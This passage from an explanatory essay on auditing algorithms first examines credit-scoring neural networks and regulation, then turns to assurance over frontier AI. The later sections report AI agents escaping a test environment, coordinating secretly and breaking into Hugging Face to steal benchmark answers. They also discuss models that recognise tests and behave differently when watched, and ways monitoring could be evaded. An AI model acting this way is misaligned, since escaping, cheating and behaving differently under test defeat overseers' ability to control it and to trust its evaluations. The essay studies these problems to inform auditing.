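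All nine can pass the tests, but several do so only with careful wording.

A fixed version of the model is the easiest feature to provide, and most of the other checks depend on it. In its guide to internal models, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) expects the euro area's largest banks, which it supervises, to store the random seeds used in training and, for some methods, the exact order of the training records. Many networks adjust their weights after each small batch of records, so the same records in a different order can produce a different network.

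Requiring a stated input range needs more thought, because the network's training data contain no recent movers and the lender would have to refer all of them to a person. If 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants had moved recently and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 1,500 hours a year, nearly the work of one full-time employee. That seems reasonable for decisions that affect 3,000 people. The lender's file instead sets a £3,000 cap on these applicants' loans, which limits the lender's losses but doesn't help anyone the network wrongly refuses.

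Checking each input separately can also miss unusual combinations, such as a very low income with a very large debt. The lender could divide income, debt and time at address into five bands each, which makes 125 combinations. Its 40,000 past loans would average 320 per combination, and it could refer any applicant whose combination contained fewer than 20 past loans. This wouldn't work with all 50 inputs, so the lender would have to choose a few and explain its choice.

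Reviewing borderline scores is not enough, because a network can give a very high or very low score to someone unlike anyone in its training data. In the fictional lending app in Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, the risk score sorts applicants into automatic approval, automatic rejection and manual review, so that person would never reach a reviewer.

A log should record the time, the model version, the inputs as the network received them, the score, the cut-off, the decision and any change a person made. For the lender, that is about half a million numbers a year, or roughly the size of a phone photo. The retention period matters more than the storage cost. The EU's AI Act sets a general minimum of six months for automatic logs, though banks also have to follow financial-services rules. Six months is too short for an auditor who has to check a claim about a whole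 year.

The lender should base its re-testing trigger on what would break its claim. A trigger of "more than 1% of decisions change" would be too loose, because 1% is 100 decisions and 40 new refusals of women would be enough to break the 5-point promise. It would be better to require the lender to run the past year's applications through every new version before release and record the new gap and the number of changed decisions.

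Each updated version should be compared with the last version that passed a full test. Otherwise, ten updates that each change 80 decisions could all stay under a limit of 100 but together change up to 800. The ECB expects banks to notice when a series of small automatic changes adds up to a material one, and to prevent material changes from taking effect automatically.

Guidelines can easily require a lender to give access to a model it built itself. If a vendor built the model, the lender needs a contract that provides this access. The ECB expects outsourcing contracts to give supervisors full and timely access to the information they need, including a model's development details. A similar clause for auditors, with a duty of confidentiality, would cost little if the lender negotiated it before buying the model.

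### A score that moves in the right direction

A model is monotonic in income if a higher income never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. The toy network described earlier has this property. Suppose retraining changes one number in it, the weight on income in unit B, from −0.5 to 1.5. For an applicant with a debt of 0.5 and an address value of 0.2, the results would be:

| Income | Unit A | Unit B | Total | Decision |
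|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.012 | Approve |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.06 | Refuse |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.55 | 0.16 | Approve |

At low incomes, unit A outputs zero, so extra income increases only unit B's output, which lowers the applicant's score. Once unit A switches on, it outweighs unit B and the score rises again. An applicant with an income of 0.04 would lose the loan if they got a modest pay rise.

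Sampling could easily miss this. An auditor who raised the applicant's income from 0.04 straight to 0.50 would see two approvals and record a pass, so each test case needs several increases of different sizes. If the problem affected 1 in 2,000 approved applicants, even a perfect test of 300 of them would have only a 14% chance of including an affected applicant. Testing all 6,340 people the lender approved last year would probably find a case, but it wouldn't prove anything about next year's applicants.

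The developer can instead build the property into the model. In the toy network, income's weight in each unit must then have the same sign as that unit's output weight, or be zero. Unit B has a negative output weight, so the training software would keep its income weight at or below zero. An auditor can confirm this by checking the signs of four numbers, as in the earlier proof.

In a deeper network, the simplest method is to forbid negative weights on income and in every later layer. With units like the lender's, the score before the final squeeze can then rise faster as income grows but can never level off. An extra £1,000 must therefore count at least as much for a high earner as for a low earner with otherwise identical details, whereas most lenders would expect it to count less. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) lists newer designs that allow more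 varied curves while keeping the guarantee.

A third option is to train freely and prove the property afterwards. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and Zhang (2020) add a penalty during training that discourages falls in the score. They then use an optimisation program to try to prove that the score never falls anywhere. If the proof fails, they increase the penalty and train again. Only the proof guarantees the property, since the penalty may miss some falls.

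*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking whether a trained network is monotonic is as hard as checking whether small changes to its inputs can alter its output. The lender could therefore use the verification tools described earlier, with the same risk that they don't finish. The problem is harder for networks that use smooth curves inside their units, but the lender's network has a curve only at the final step. That step never changes the order of scores, so the checker can ignore it.

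Developers can meet a monotonicity requirement. According to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, monotonic boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, are the de facto standard in credit modelling. The constraint can also have little effect on accuracy. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) found no significant difference in accuracy between constrained and unconstrained methods on a popular set of credit records.

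The same paper shows that one-input rules can be too weak. Credit records often count late payments separately by length, such as 30 to 59 days late and 60 to 89 days late. A model could lower the score for each kind of late payment, as it should, but lower it more for the shorter delay. A borrower who was 50 days late would then improve their score by waiting two more weeks to pay. Preventing this requires a further rule, which the paper calls pairwise monotonicity. Under this rule, one more long delay must lower the score at least as much as one more short delay would.

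A guideline that requires a model's output to move in one direction as an input increases should list the inputs it covers, because many have no agreed direction. Having no credit cards gives a lender little information, two may be reassuring, and twelve may be a bad sign. Age raises legal questions as well as statistical ones. The guideline should also define "everything else stays the same" for cases where one input depends on another. If the network uses the ratio of debt to income, a test that raises income has to recalculate the ratio.

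Monotonicity is a modest requirement, since a network that ignored income or refused everybody would meet it. It also doesn't directly affect the approval gap between men and women, which could grow if men earn more and the network gives income more weight. But it rules out decisions that almost everybody would call wrong, and an auditor can prove that a network meets it.

### Rewriting "must be explainable" and "must be unbiased"

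"The model must be explainable" is too vague a requirement for auditors to apply consistently. One auditor might accept a chart of feature attributions, another might want a rule a customer could follow, and a third might want a model simple enough to work through by hand. As Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?*, explainability is a key principle of the AI Act, but the Act doesn't specify a technique for achieving it in an audit. They also distinguish explainability from auditability, which is whether outsiders can systematically check a system against a standard, so a model can be auditable even if nobody can explain it.

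The lender could attach a chart to every refusal letter and comply with the vague wording, although the charts can mislead in the ways described earlier. A requirement that a lender could fail might read:

> For each refused application, the lender states at least one change that would have led the same version of the model to approve it. An auditor who makes that change and reruns the model gets an approval.

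The Compact article gives an example of a reason for refusing a loan: the applicant would have got it with €500 more monthly income or a mortgage €50,000 smaller. An auditor can test hundreds of such statements in minutes.

This wording depends on the model being monotonic. In the altered toy network, the applicant with an income of 0.10 could get the loan by earning more than about 0.41, but the smallest change that works is to earn less than 0.05. A letter saying that the applicant could get the loan by earning less than 0.05 would be true and would meet the requirement as drafted. If the network were monotonic, the smallest change that worked would always be an increase, and any larger increase would work too.

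The statement applies only to the version of the model that made the decision. An applicant who spends a year raising her income may then be assessed by a retrained network, and the letter should warn her of this.

"The model must be unbiased" has the same fault, because it leaves each reader to choose a measure. The lender's claim is already most of the way to a better version:

> Over each calendar year, the approval rates for men and women differ by less than 5 percentage points. Everyone who sees a provisional decision counts as an applicant. The lender states how it determined applicants' gender, what share of applicants it could not determine gender for, and how much this could change the result.

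The second sentence prevents the lender from recording discouraged women as withdrawn. The third prevents it from using missing data as an excuse, as happened in many of the published New York hiring audits. A guideline could add a similar sentence about interest rates.

### Should high-stakes models have to be readable?

A regulator could go much further and forbid opaque models where the stakes are high. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in a journal in 2019), where she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict.

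Rudin's claim is mainly about data that come as meaningful columns, such as income and debt. With such data, simple and complex models often perform about equally well after proper data preparation. In Rudin's work on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of records. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions considerably.

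The paper also compares COMPAS, the reoffending tool discussed earlier, with an equally accurate model that uses three short rules about age and past crimes. An algorithm found these rules by searching the data for the best short list, though they look like something a judge might have made up. The lender's hand-set scorecard looks similar but didn't come from such a search, so an auditor can't tell from a rule's appearance whether there is evidence for it.

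Rudin objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model, partly on logical grounds. If the simpler model always matched the original, a lender could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which ones.

Complicated models are also easier to misuse. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. Rudin adds that COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this. Judges could see such an omission at once in a model simple enough to read.

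The paper proposes two rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

Later evidence on credit data partly supports Rudin. The 2023 monotonicity paper found that transparent neural networks were good enough for its credit records. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* cites a systematic benchmark in which deep networks did no better than boosted trees on standard credit tables. But a boosted model may contain hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to read as a whole. The benchmark therefore suggests that the lender doesn't need a neural network, but it doesn't show that a scorecard would be enough.

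The case is also weaker for data that doesn't come as a table of meaningful columns, such as the raw sequences of card or bank transactions that some lenders feed into neural networks. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, though she thinks developers can make such models partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

Defenders of opaque models argue that a model should be judged by how it behaves in tests. Taylor and colleagues add that the need for explanation depends on what the model is used for. An insurer might use a neural network to sort a long list of injuries into a few categories, then feed those categories into a readable model that estimates the cost of claims. Evidence that the categories are sensible would usually be enough. If a network estimates the costs itself, the insurer will usually have to explain why the total changed from one date to the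 next.

This defence is a good argument against a ban. A well-tested network is better supported than an untested scorecard, and Amsterdam's model failed in its pilot even though it was readable. But the simplest readable models are also easier to test from outside, as the experiments with weighted sums showed.

The stricter of Rudin's rules has difficulty meeting the first test. Rudin writes that interpretability depends on the field and can't have an all-purpose definition, so two auditors could disagree about whether a model with 40 rules qualifies. The rule also needs a tolerance for "equally well". The milder rule avoids most of these problems because it requires only a comparison.

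The two camps are closer on this point than they sound. The explainability specialists quoted by Taylor and colleagues advise actuaries to show decision-makers a range of models, from a simple regression to a neural network, and let them choose a level of complexity they are comfortable with. If explanation is a priority, the specialists recommend starting with a design meant to be explainable.

For the lender, the comparison might show a default rate of 4.6% for the network and 5.0% for a weighted-sum model that approved the same number of people. On 6,340 loans, the network would prevent about 25 defaults a year, saving about £125,000 at a loss of £5,000 per default. Both default rates would be estimates because of the missing repayment records, but the board could still weigh the saving against the extra cost of auditing the network and the harm from refusals that are harder to contest.

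A lender that wants its neural network approved has little reason to build a strong alternative to compare it with. The guideline should therefore specify the benchmark, for example a monotonic weighted sum fitted to the same loans with the same inputs, and ensure that the auditor gets the data needed to improve that benchmark. When the inputs are 50 ordinary columns of financial data, it seems fair to make the lender show that the network's advantage is large enough to matter. A ban on networks would be harder to justify, because it would also exclude those that had passed this test.

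### What current rules ask for

The main US guidance on bank models was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it in April 2026 with SR 26-2, the revised guidance mentioned earlier. SR 26-2 covers networks like the lender's but excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents that act on their own. The agencies describe several of the nine features as good practice, including a clear statement of purpose, testing on new data and continued monitoring. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, they suggest that measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical.

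The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Its examiners now have a more general document in place of one about the lender's exact kind of model.

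In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners assess AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for, and when a person should review its output or suspend it. The framework does not require this documentation, because it creates no new expectations for banks.

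The ECB asks for much more. Its guide covers the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need, which often influence lending decisions too. Banks need the supervisor's permission to use these models, so the guide has more practical force than its name suggests. The ECB generally expects a switch from a mostly traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning to count as a material change. The lender's move from scorecard to network would be such a switch. A bank has to show that a model's performance justifies its complexity, test how much random variation in training affects the results, and be able to replicate individual decisions. A consultancy note, Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, confirms that the June 2026 update kept these expectations.

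The ECB also wants banks to identify how much each key input contributed to each prediction. The earlier results on feature attribution show that a bank could produce those figures without learning what would happen if an input changed. The ECB partly allows for this in its guide, since it expects banks to document the weaknesses of their explanation tools and review them at least once a year.

The EU's AI Act will be binding on lenders. Its duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness were due to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The duties include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs and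 human oversight, and developers must declare their system's accuracy. The Act doesn't require monotonic behaviour or a simpler benchmark, and it sets no limit on gaps between groups. For credit models, the developer normally carries out the required conformity assessment itself.

Orrick notes that the amendments also widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This could ease the shortage of records on traits such as race, which has weakened many audits.

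US credit law is narrower and already binding. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them, and a low score isn't a sufficient reason. For points systems, the official commentary describes a method of finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. For example, suppose an applicant earns £35,000 and has rented her current home for one year. Everybody who passes the old scorecard with exactly 50 points has 30 for their address and 20 for their income. She matches them on income but falls 30 points short on address, so the lender would give "length of residence" as the reason.

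A network has no points to compare, so lenders often use attributions. The reasons a lender gives must describe factors it actually used, which rules out any method that can attribute influence to an input the model ignores, as conditional Shapley values can. The commentary doesn't require a lender to say how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have changed the decision, so the rewritten requirement above would give her more information than US law requires.

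European aviation has a stricter regime. Developers of ordinary aircraft software trace each piece of code to a written requirement, but weights set by training can't be traced this way. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for "learning assurance" instead. The developer has to define the conditions in which the model will operate, such as weather and light, and show that the training data cover them. The developer then tests the model on separate data, and tests it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The guidance covers only models that finish learning before they enter service.

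A lender could copy most of these steps, but they would give it weaker evidence because it can't check whether the people it refused would have repaid. A developer testing a camera that detects runways can check whether each picture contains a runway.

The rules differ most in how they treat methods that people set by hand:

| Rules | Would they cover the lender's network? | Would they cover its hand-set scorecard? |
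|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Yes, at a large bank | Probably not, if no theory supports the points |
| ECB guide | Yes, if the network helps to set the bank's capital | Not the expectations on machine learning |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 | Probably not |
| US rules on refusal reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation learning assurance | Yes, if it were part of an aircraft | No, hand-written logic goes through ordinary software checks |

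The AI Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude systems based on classical heuristics. A lender that used a computer to tune a scorecard's points on past loans would have a harder time arguing that the Act didn't apply than one that set the points by hand. The ECB doesn't treat logistic regression as machine learning. Banks have to record each time staff use their own judgement to override a model's output, and measure whether overrides make the results better or worse. The ECB regards an excessive number of overrides as a strong sign that something is wrong with the model's design.

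Aviation has a good reason to treat hand-written logic differently, because engineers must still justify it against a requirement. The other exclusions are harder to defend. Someone refused a loan because of an arbitrary 30-point rule is no better off than someone refused by a network. In its framework for examiners, the OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by possible consequences instead of the technology's sophistication. It says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

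A guideline for lenders could follow that principle and apply to any automated method that refuses people credit. The old scorecard would easily meet several of the nine requirements, because it has a fixed version, its reasons are easy to state, and every rule moves the score in the expected direction. It would have trouble meeting the requirement for declared error measures. It would also have trouble with the benchmark, because comparison with a weighted sum fitted to the lender's own repayment records might show that the committee's points were losing the lender money and turning away good borrowers.

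## Can anyone give reasonable assurance over the most capable AI systems?

A guideline for lenders can name the decision, the inputs and the people affected, but nobody can list these for a general-purpose model, which may write code, answer medical questions, or work for hours as an agent that operates other software. An auditor can still give reasonable assurance over some narrow claims about such a model or its developer, but not yet over the claim people care about most, that the model is safe.

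### What changes with a general-purpose model

The lender's scorecard distinguishes 16 kinds of applicant and its network takes 50 numbers, but a general-purpose model accepts any text. An auditor can't draw a random sample of its future uses, because users keep inventing new ones. Some users also try to make the model fail. If a model gives dangerous help in response to 1 in 100,000 hostile requests, an attacker whose software sends a million can expect about ten successes, and more if the software learns from failed attempts.

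There is also no set of audit criteria for frontier AI that is both universally accepted and detailed enough to use, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. By "frontier" they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that arise from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI leave out this last category, so two auditors could both report on "safety" while examining different harms.

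The accountancy bodies' 2025 paper on AI assurance makes a similar admission when it urges accountants to help develop the criteria and assurance requirements for AI, according to a summary by the New York accountants' society (NYSSCPA, 2025). Without suitable criteria, a practitioner can't accept an engagement to provide either reasonable or limited assurance.

A developer can change how an AI system behaves without touching the model's weights, by editing its standing instructions, relaxing a filter or connecting it to a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that frequent updates can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and that auditors haven't agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that audit methods are also changing too slowly.

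### When a model may recognise a test

Goyal and colleagues write in their study of access, data and compute that models are also becoming "eval-aware", meaning that a model may recognise when it is being tested.

A test result applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Auditors can no longer take that for granted, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. Suppose a model doesn't misbehave in 3,000 trials. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials and never misbehaves when suspicious, only the other 120 are informative, and they support a limit of 1 in 40. The limit would be weaker still if the model suspected a test in some of those 120 trials without showing it.

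The auditor also needs to know how often the model treats real customer work as a possible test. If it does so as often as in the audit's tests, this behavior doesn't make those tests unrepresentative.

Some of the remedies for a dishonest lender don't help here. Matching fingerprints prove that the tested model is the one customers use, but a model with the same weights can be careful in a test and careless elsewhere. Records of real use are better evidence, if the developer keeps them and privacy rules let an auditor read them. The auditor can also look inside the model for signs that it is holding back, although the detectors described earlier worked much less well on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data.

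### Four proposed levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to indicate how much assurance an audit can support. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they are unusually frank about what each level would miss.

| Level | Time and access | Main work | What auditors could still miss |
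|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Can query several versions of one system and see some internal information. | Test for dangerous capabilities, read documents, interview key staff | Concealment, undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the internals of key systems, plus samples of logs, decision records and staff from several departments. | Repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the audited model is the one in use, compare policy with practice | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
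| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, training data and internal safety messages. | Monitor training and releases continuously, review major decisions as they happen | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Adds tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections. | Several independent teams check hardware and records and try to defeat their own checks | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

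They recommend that all frontier AI get at least an AAL-1 audit now, and that the most advanced developers soon aim for AAL-2. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These are small sums for the largest developers.

Their example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that in three weeks of testing "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". It has the same negative form as an accountant's limited assurance conclusion. They accept that some other professions wouldn't call such work an audit. The AAL-2 example is positive but narrow, stating that the auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one deployment. Only at AAL-3 would a conclusion about the company as a whole be "highly likely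 to be true", which comes closest to reasonable assurance.

However, the AALs mostly rank access and effort, while reasonable assurance depends on the risk of being wrong about a particular claim. An auditor with AAL-2 access might well give reasonable assurance that a company ran a specified set of tests before a release, but couldn't give reasonable assurance that the tests would have caught every serious danger.

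The levels make the company the subject of the audit, because a sound finding about one model can mislead people about its developer. A developer may have research models, special versions for customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose it runs 20 systems and one is dangerous. An auditor who picks three at random has a 15% chance of including it, and an auditor who examines three that the company suggests may have no chance. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat carries them out piece by piece as an agent. Strong protection for the public product won't help if a thief can copy the weights from a research server.

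### What stands in the way of the higher levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

One obstacle to reasonable assurance is proving that a company has disclosed every model. AAL-3 therefore relies on accounting for the company's computing power. If the records explain all the use of its chips, a secret training run is unlikely. But this accounting is technically difficult and depends on logs that the company can't alter undetected. AAL-4 would also require checks on the chips themselves.

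Confidentiality is another obstacle. Developers fear that auditors will leak secrets, and auditors don't want developers to see their tests in advance. Secure computing environments can in principle protect both the secrets and the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one with software from OpenMined, but when the paper came out they had tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

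Independent experts are also scarce, since many people who know these systems well own shares in the companies that build them. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist firm whose fees came equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues think the benchmark may have to be higher for frontier AI, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

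A developer can keep an audit at a low level by refusing access. ISAE 3000 partly addresses this by not allowing an engagement to drop to limited assurance for lack of evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Without such a rule, the companies with the most to hide could choose AAL-1 and publish a clean report.

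### Six days at OpenAI

The best-known recent test of outside scrutiny followed an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, to steal the answers to a benchmark. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI didn't know this was happening, according to Fortune (2026).

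OpenAI then let in three researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days and invited the researchers back twice when the first data proved inadequate. Under the other terms, which Goyal and colleagues list, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

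The work covered only events from 7 to 13 July. The resulting 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account. Redwood Research says the researchers didn't see OpenAI's account before publication and that checking its claims was outside their scope.

These terms don't fit neatly into the four levels. Six days is much less than the few weeks that AAL-1 usually takes, and the ban on querying the main model rules out the most basic kind of AAL-1 test. But the researchers saw internal records of the agents' actions and reasoning, which an auditor with ordinary test access would not get.

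Such records can be strong evidence that something happened. For example, a few clear messages between agents are enough to show that they coordinated. It takes far more evidence to show that something didn't happen, and records from one week can't establish that no agent attacked another company in June, or that OpenAI has since fixed the cause. The terms could therefore support firm findings about parts of that week, and perhaps limited assurance over a specific statement about it. They couldn't support reasonable assurance over OpenAI's safety controls, and the researchers didn't offer any.

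The dates also excluded evidence that might explain why the break-in was possible. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months earlier, and that executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. An auditor at AAL-2 would ask for decision records and interview staff about such matters.

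OpenAI's right to edit the report seems to have done less damage than it could have. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. Auditors normally let a company correct factual errors, but emphasis is part of the conclusion, so a reader would want to know what changed.

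Platformer points out that OpenAI volunteered the access and didn't have to publish so much detail. Goyal and colleagues add that the break-in didn't trigger California's reporting law, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. That would clearly be better than negotiating terms after the damage, when the company has most reason to limit them.

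### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models and prevent them from hacking other systems. They also promised internal teams to deal with the risks, outside auditors or evaluators to assess the controls, and an independent board committee to review progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no announced means of enforcement.

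The companies have since agreed dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

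The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. Oddly, a company may also hire its auditor a month before its standards for controls are due. An auditor hired early could usefully criticise weak drafts, but one that helps to write the standards would later be judging its own work. If the company writes them alone, the accord will have the same weakness as the EU's platform audits, where companies largely set their own benchmarks.

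The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Another professional auditor complains of a similar problem in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both stand to gain from rules that favour established firms, but they are right about the gap, because a developer could keep a promise to hire "an external auditor" by hiring a friendly consultancy for a week.

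A partial definition already existed in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 people signed it eleven days before the accord. It says that AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also says that evaluators should control what they write and disclose how much access they had. The letter asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements.

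Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that it has begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Its other evaluators include Accenture, a large consultancy, and whether that arrangement would satisfy the letter depends on what other business the two companies do together. The arrangement is also Anthropic's own, and Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether it will create meaningful oversight.

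### Controls and behaviour

Assurance over a developer's controls is different from assurance over a model's behaviour. If a developer says it doesn't release a model until its security team has tested it, an auditor can check that control with release records, test logs and interviews. The release records can't prove that the model won't break into other companies' systems, which is a claim about its behaviour.

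Suppose a company says it runs every hacking test in an environment with no internet connection. An auditor could confirm that engineers set up each environment according to the specification, and might give reasonable assurance on that claim. A capable agent could still find a way out that the engineers missed. A record of network traffic, stored where the agents can't alter it, would be better evidence that nothing escaped.

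PwC UK (2025) offers formal independent assurance over AI controls and describes this as separate from its advisory work, which includes testing and validating AI tools. A customer who read only the new service's name, "Assurance for AI", could easily miss the difference.

The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) try to combine the two kinds of work in an offering, announced in October 2026, that pairs a SOC 2 examination with a certificate called AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. According to a press release from Fieldguide (2026), which holds the certificate, AIUC-1 covers data protection, limits on what an agent may do, resistance to attack and prevention of errors.

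This is a sensible combination, since each half covers something the other can't. Quarterly testing is also much better than a single report, although a company that updates its agent every week would make about 13 changes between tests. But Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two bodies describe the offering as a review of business risk. It suits a company deciding whether to trust a vendor's agent with its customers' data, though it doesn't appear to be designed to find out what a frontier developer's unreleased models can do.

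| Scheme | Developer's controls | Model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the company's own statements | Tests of one system |
| AAL-2 | Direct evidence from samples | New and repeated tests of key systems |
| Hugging Face investigation | Not its main subject | Agents' behaviour in one week |
| White House accord | Outside assessment, with standards left to each company | No agreed limit |
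| SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | An accountant's opinion | Technical tests every quarter |
| PwC UK's assurance service | Formal assurance | Testing is a separate advisory service |

### Worth having, or worse than nothing?

Brundage and colleagues argue that even AAL-1 gives better evidence than a company's assessment of itself, and that AAL-2 can expose negligence, selectively reported test results, and policies that staff don't follow. Supporters of early audits don't claim that these audits can prove a model safe. Public disclosure can't replace them, because some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors. Auditors can learn how to inspect a frontier developer only by inspecting one, and the visit to OpenAI showed that even the planned length of a first investigation can be badly wrong.

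The opposing worry, which Desai raises, is that customers may mistake narrow findings for a wider endorsement. The Fieldguide press release, for example, says that the certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely", a much broader claim than that they passed tests in four areas. The mistake could be more serious with a frontier developer. If a government or a board relaxed other precautions because of a clean AAL-1 report, people could be less safe than if there had been no audit, even if everything in the report were true.

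The case for auditing now seems stronger, mainly because the alternative is to rely on what companies say about themselves. But that case depends on the reports being hard to misuse, and the accord does nothing to ensure that. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its level of assurance, scope and assumptions. They also want an official body to check the auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, and they propose that a certificate lapse or drop to a lower level when a material change breaks one of its assumptions. Under that rule, a developer that connected its model to a powerful new tool in January could no longer advertise a clean report from December.
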